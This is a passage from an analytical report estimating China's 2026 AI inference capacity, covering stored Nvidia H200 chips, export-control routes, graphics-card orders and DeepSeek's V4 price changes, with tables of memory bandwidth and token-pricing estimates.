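Few of the H200 chips seem to have reached the mainland. About 600,000 are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hasn't approved large-scale imports, according to two anonymous sources in the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The story also cites a July report by The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

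On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation products to China and had no current plans to resume. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She didn't give a reason for the halt. The H20 belongs to the same generation, so the halt presumably applies to it too.

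The $2.4 billion allows a rough check on the number of chips. A year ago, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or $37,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's sales would be 64,000 chips, and at half that price, 129,000. If some were H20s, which are cheaper, the number would be higher. The next table compares the bandwidth of these imports with the 2.66 million TB/s of all the Ascends with HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The rows overlap, so they can't be added.

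| H200s | Number | Bandwidth, million TB/s | Relative to 2026 Ascends with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received in the mainland, if five companies got 10,000 each | 50,000 | 0.24 | 9% |
| Bought with the $2.4 billion | 64,000 to 129,000 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 12% to 23% |
| Beijing's reported limit | under 200,000 | under 0.96 | under 36% |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 2.9 | 108% |

The stock of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because the chips would have cost about $11 billion even at half of last year's price. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, or suppliers may have sent them to Hong Kong before the buyers paid. The actual stock could also be much smaller.

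If it is even roughly right, though, Beijing could roughly double this year's supply of new HBM bandwidth by approving the imports. 600,000 H200s could generate about 31 trillion V4-Pro tokens per day with 64,000-token contexts, based on Ant Group's tests of the H20, which has the same memory bandwidth as the H200. The 2026 Ascends with HBM could generate about 29 trillion.

This is a serious problem for the claim that HBM supply limits Chinese inference, though not for the narrower claim that HBM limits how many accelerators China can make. A government desperate for more inference would presumably let the chips in. Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power now so that Chinese companies keep buying from Huawei and its domestic rivals. The internet companies that have to serve users may disagree, and Nvidia's halt means Beijing can't count on getting more H200s later if it changes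 its mind.

Chinese companies are also buying memory bandwidth without HBM. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards presumably use GDDR7 graphics memory, like the RTX Pro 6000, which has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Even at half that bandwidth per card, the order would supply 2.4 million TB/s, almost as much as the year's Ascend chips with HBM.

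These are only orders so far, and Beijing could block them too. Graphics cards also usually have slower connections to one another than data-centre accelerators, which makes them less suitable for spreading a large mixture-of-experts model over many chips. But models with small caches need much less from each chip's memory, so the cards could handle a lot of ordinary traffic. The size of the order shows that Chinese companies want far more accelerators than they can get from Huawei, and that they will accept chips without HBM.

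### Smuggled chips and data centres abroad

Prices for Nvidia chips inside China have risen much faster than prices for Huawei chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a seller was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each. Like the prices of loose HBM stacks, these prices suggest that smuggled supply falls well short of demand.

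The H200 server works out to 750,000 yuan per chip, three times the price of a 950DT, though the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The comparison is rough because the server price includes other parts. A shortage of HBM alone wouldn't explain such a large difference, so buyers must also be paying for something else, such as faster arithmetic, better software or the ability to train models.

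Reliable counts of smuggled accelerators are hard to find. In 2024, the US Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. This is part of a wider investigation into companies suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) connects another possible route, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, to a loophole in the export rules.

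Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allows each approved company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland. If a company installed 10,000 at home and 90,000 in Malaysia, the ones in Malaysia would have as much memory bandwidth as 108,000 Ascend 950DTs. If ten companies did the same, their chips abroad would have a combined 4.3 million TB/s, 1.6 times as much as the 2026 Ascends with HBM.

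That is an upper limit, since Nvidia has stopped shipping and nobody has published how much of the allowance the companies used. Rented accelerators would add to it, but their number is also unknown. The November rule on foreign data centres targets this rented capacity. If Washington refuses most of the licences, Chinese companies will depend more on chips in China in 2027, and HBM supply there will matter more.

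### Price rises and limits at Chinese model developers

DeepSeek has given the clearest statement by a Chinese developer that it lacks serving capacity. When it released V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected V4-Pro to become much cheaper once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes (groups of tightly connected accelerators) in the second half of the year, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*.

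TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* identifies these as 950PR supernodes and says DeepSeek warned that throughput would be limited until they arrived. If so, DeepSeek was waiting for a chip that probably contains no HBM. DeepSeek's warning is strong evidence of an accelerator shortage, but not of an HBM shortage in particular.

DeepSeek's prices have since moved in both directions. These are its charges in US dollars per million output tokens:

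| Period | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in April 2026 | 0.28 | 3.48 |
| After the price cut in May | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| From 16 August, peak | 1.32 | 3.96 |

The price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell before Huawei's new chips were due and rose in August, when the chips should have been arriving. Demand may have grown faster than supply, or the chips may have been late. The peak price is only 14% above the launch price, so much of the August increase reversed a discount.

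DeepSeek charges the peak price on weekdays in China, for three hours from 9 a.m. and four hours from 2 p.m. DeepSeek had emailed customers that it would double prices at busy times from mid-July, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026). It seems to have postponed the change, because its prices were still the same at all hours when it replaced them in August. It said it was adjusting prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, describes the aim as getting customers to move work to quieter periods. CloudBase, a cloud service that resells the models, also cited service stability in its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026).

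One would expect a company with too few chips for working hours to behave this way. But DeepSeek also more than doubled its prices for nights and weekends, when it should have capacity to spare. Rai reports that DeepSeek was raising a large amount of money and preparing to list its shares, so it had a reason to charge more even without a shortage.

V4-Pro's peak prices in yuan tripled for uncached input, rose 4.5-fold for output and rose 12-fold for cached input, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The larger increase for output than for uncached input is consistent with decode chips being scarcer than prefill chips. Stored caches take up DRAM and flash, which have also become more expensive. But these price differences are weak evidence of scarcity, because cached input had cost almost nothing before and DeepSeek hasn't explained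 why the increases differed.

DeepSeek's usage limits are fairly generous. Its *Models & Pricing* lists a maximum of 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro and 2,500 for V4-Flash. If the limit applies to each customer, one customer sending 64,000-token requests could occupy about 16 of Ant Group's H20s.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that other Chinese developers had also raised prices and stopped selling subscriptions with unlimited use. But it also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage to cope with demand. Those companies can buy Nvidia's best accelerators, which have far more HBM than Huawei's chips. Rapid growth in demand can therefore lead to higher prices and usage limits even where export controls don't apply.

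### Why Chinese tokens are still cheap

Low prices are a reasonable objection to the claim that Chinese companies lack the memory to generate tokens, since a shortage should make tokens expensive. Even at peak hours, V4-Pro costs $3.96 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 in August.

Part of the price difference arises because customers will pay more for Fable 5, a more capable model, and Anthropic's price includes whatever profit it can make. Price comparisons between developers are therefore weak evidence of their hardware costs.

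Efficient models can also lower prices. Analysts cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* credit V4's low price partly to its small caches and to a design that needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation for very long contexts. A provider can then earn a decent income per chip from low-priced tokens because each chip generates so many.

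Suppose a 950DT runs V4-Pro as fast as Ant Group's H20s did with 64,000-token inputs, after adjusting for bandwidth. It would generate about 500 tokens per second, or 43 million per day. At the price before August, the chip would earn $38 per day and take 2.7 years to recover its $37,000 cost. At the new prices, averaged over the week, it would earn about $103 per day and recover its cost in one year. The calculation leaves out electricity, the rest of the server and idle time, as well as income from input tokens.

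The old price would therefore barely have paid for new chips at September's prices. DeepSeek may have been willing to accept that. Yicai Global's analysts also saw the May price cut as an attempt to get developers to build on its platform, and investors can fund such a strategy for a while. The August increase makes buying new chips much easier to justify.

Huawei chips also handle only part of DeepSeek's traffic, so the company doesn't have to generate every token on new Chinese chips. A company that bought accelerators years ago can keep using them to sell cheap tokens while new ones become scarce and expensive. Prices would then stay low until demand exceeded the old hardware's capacity.
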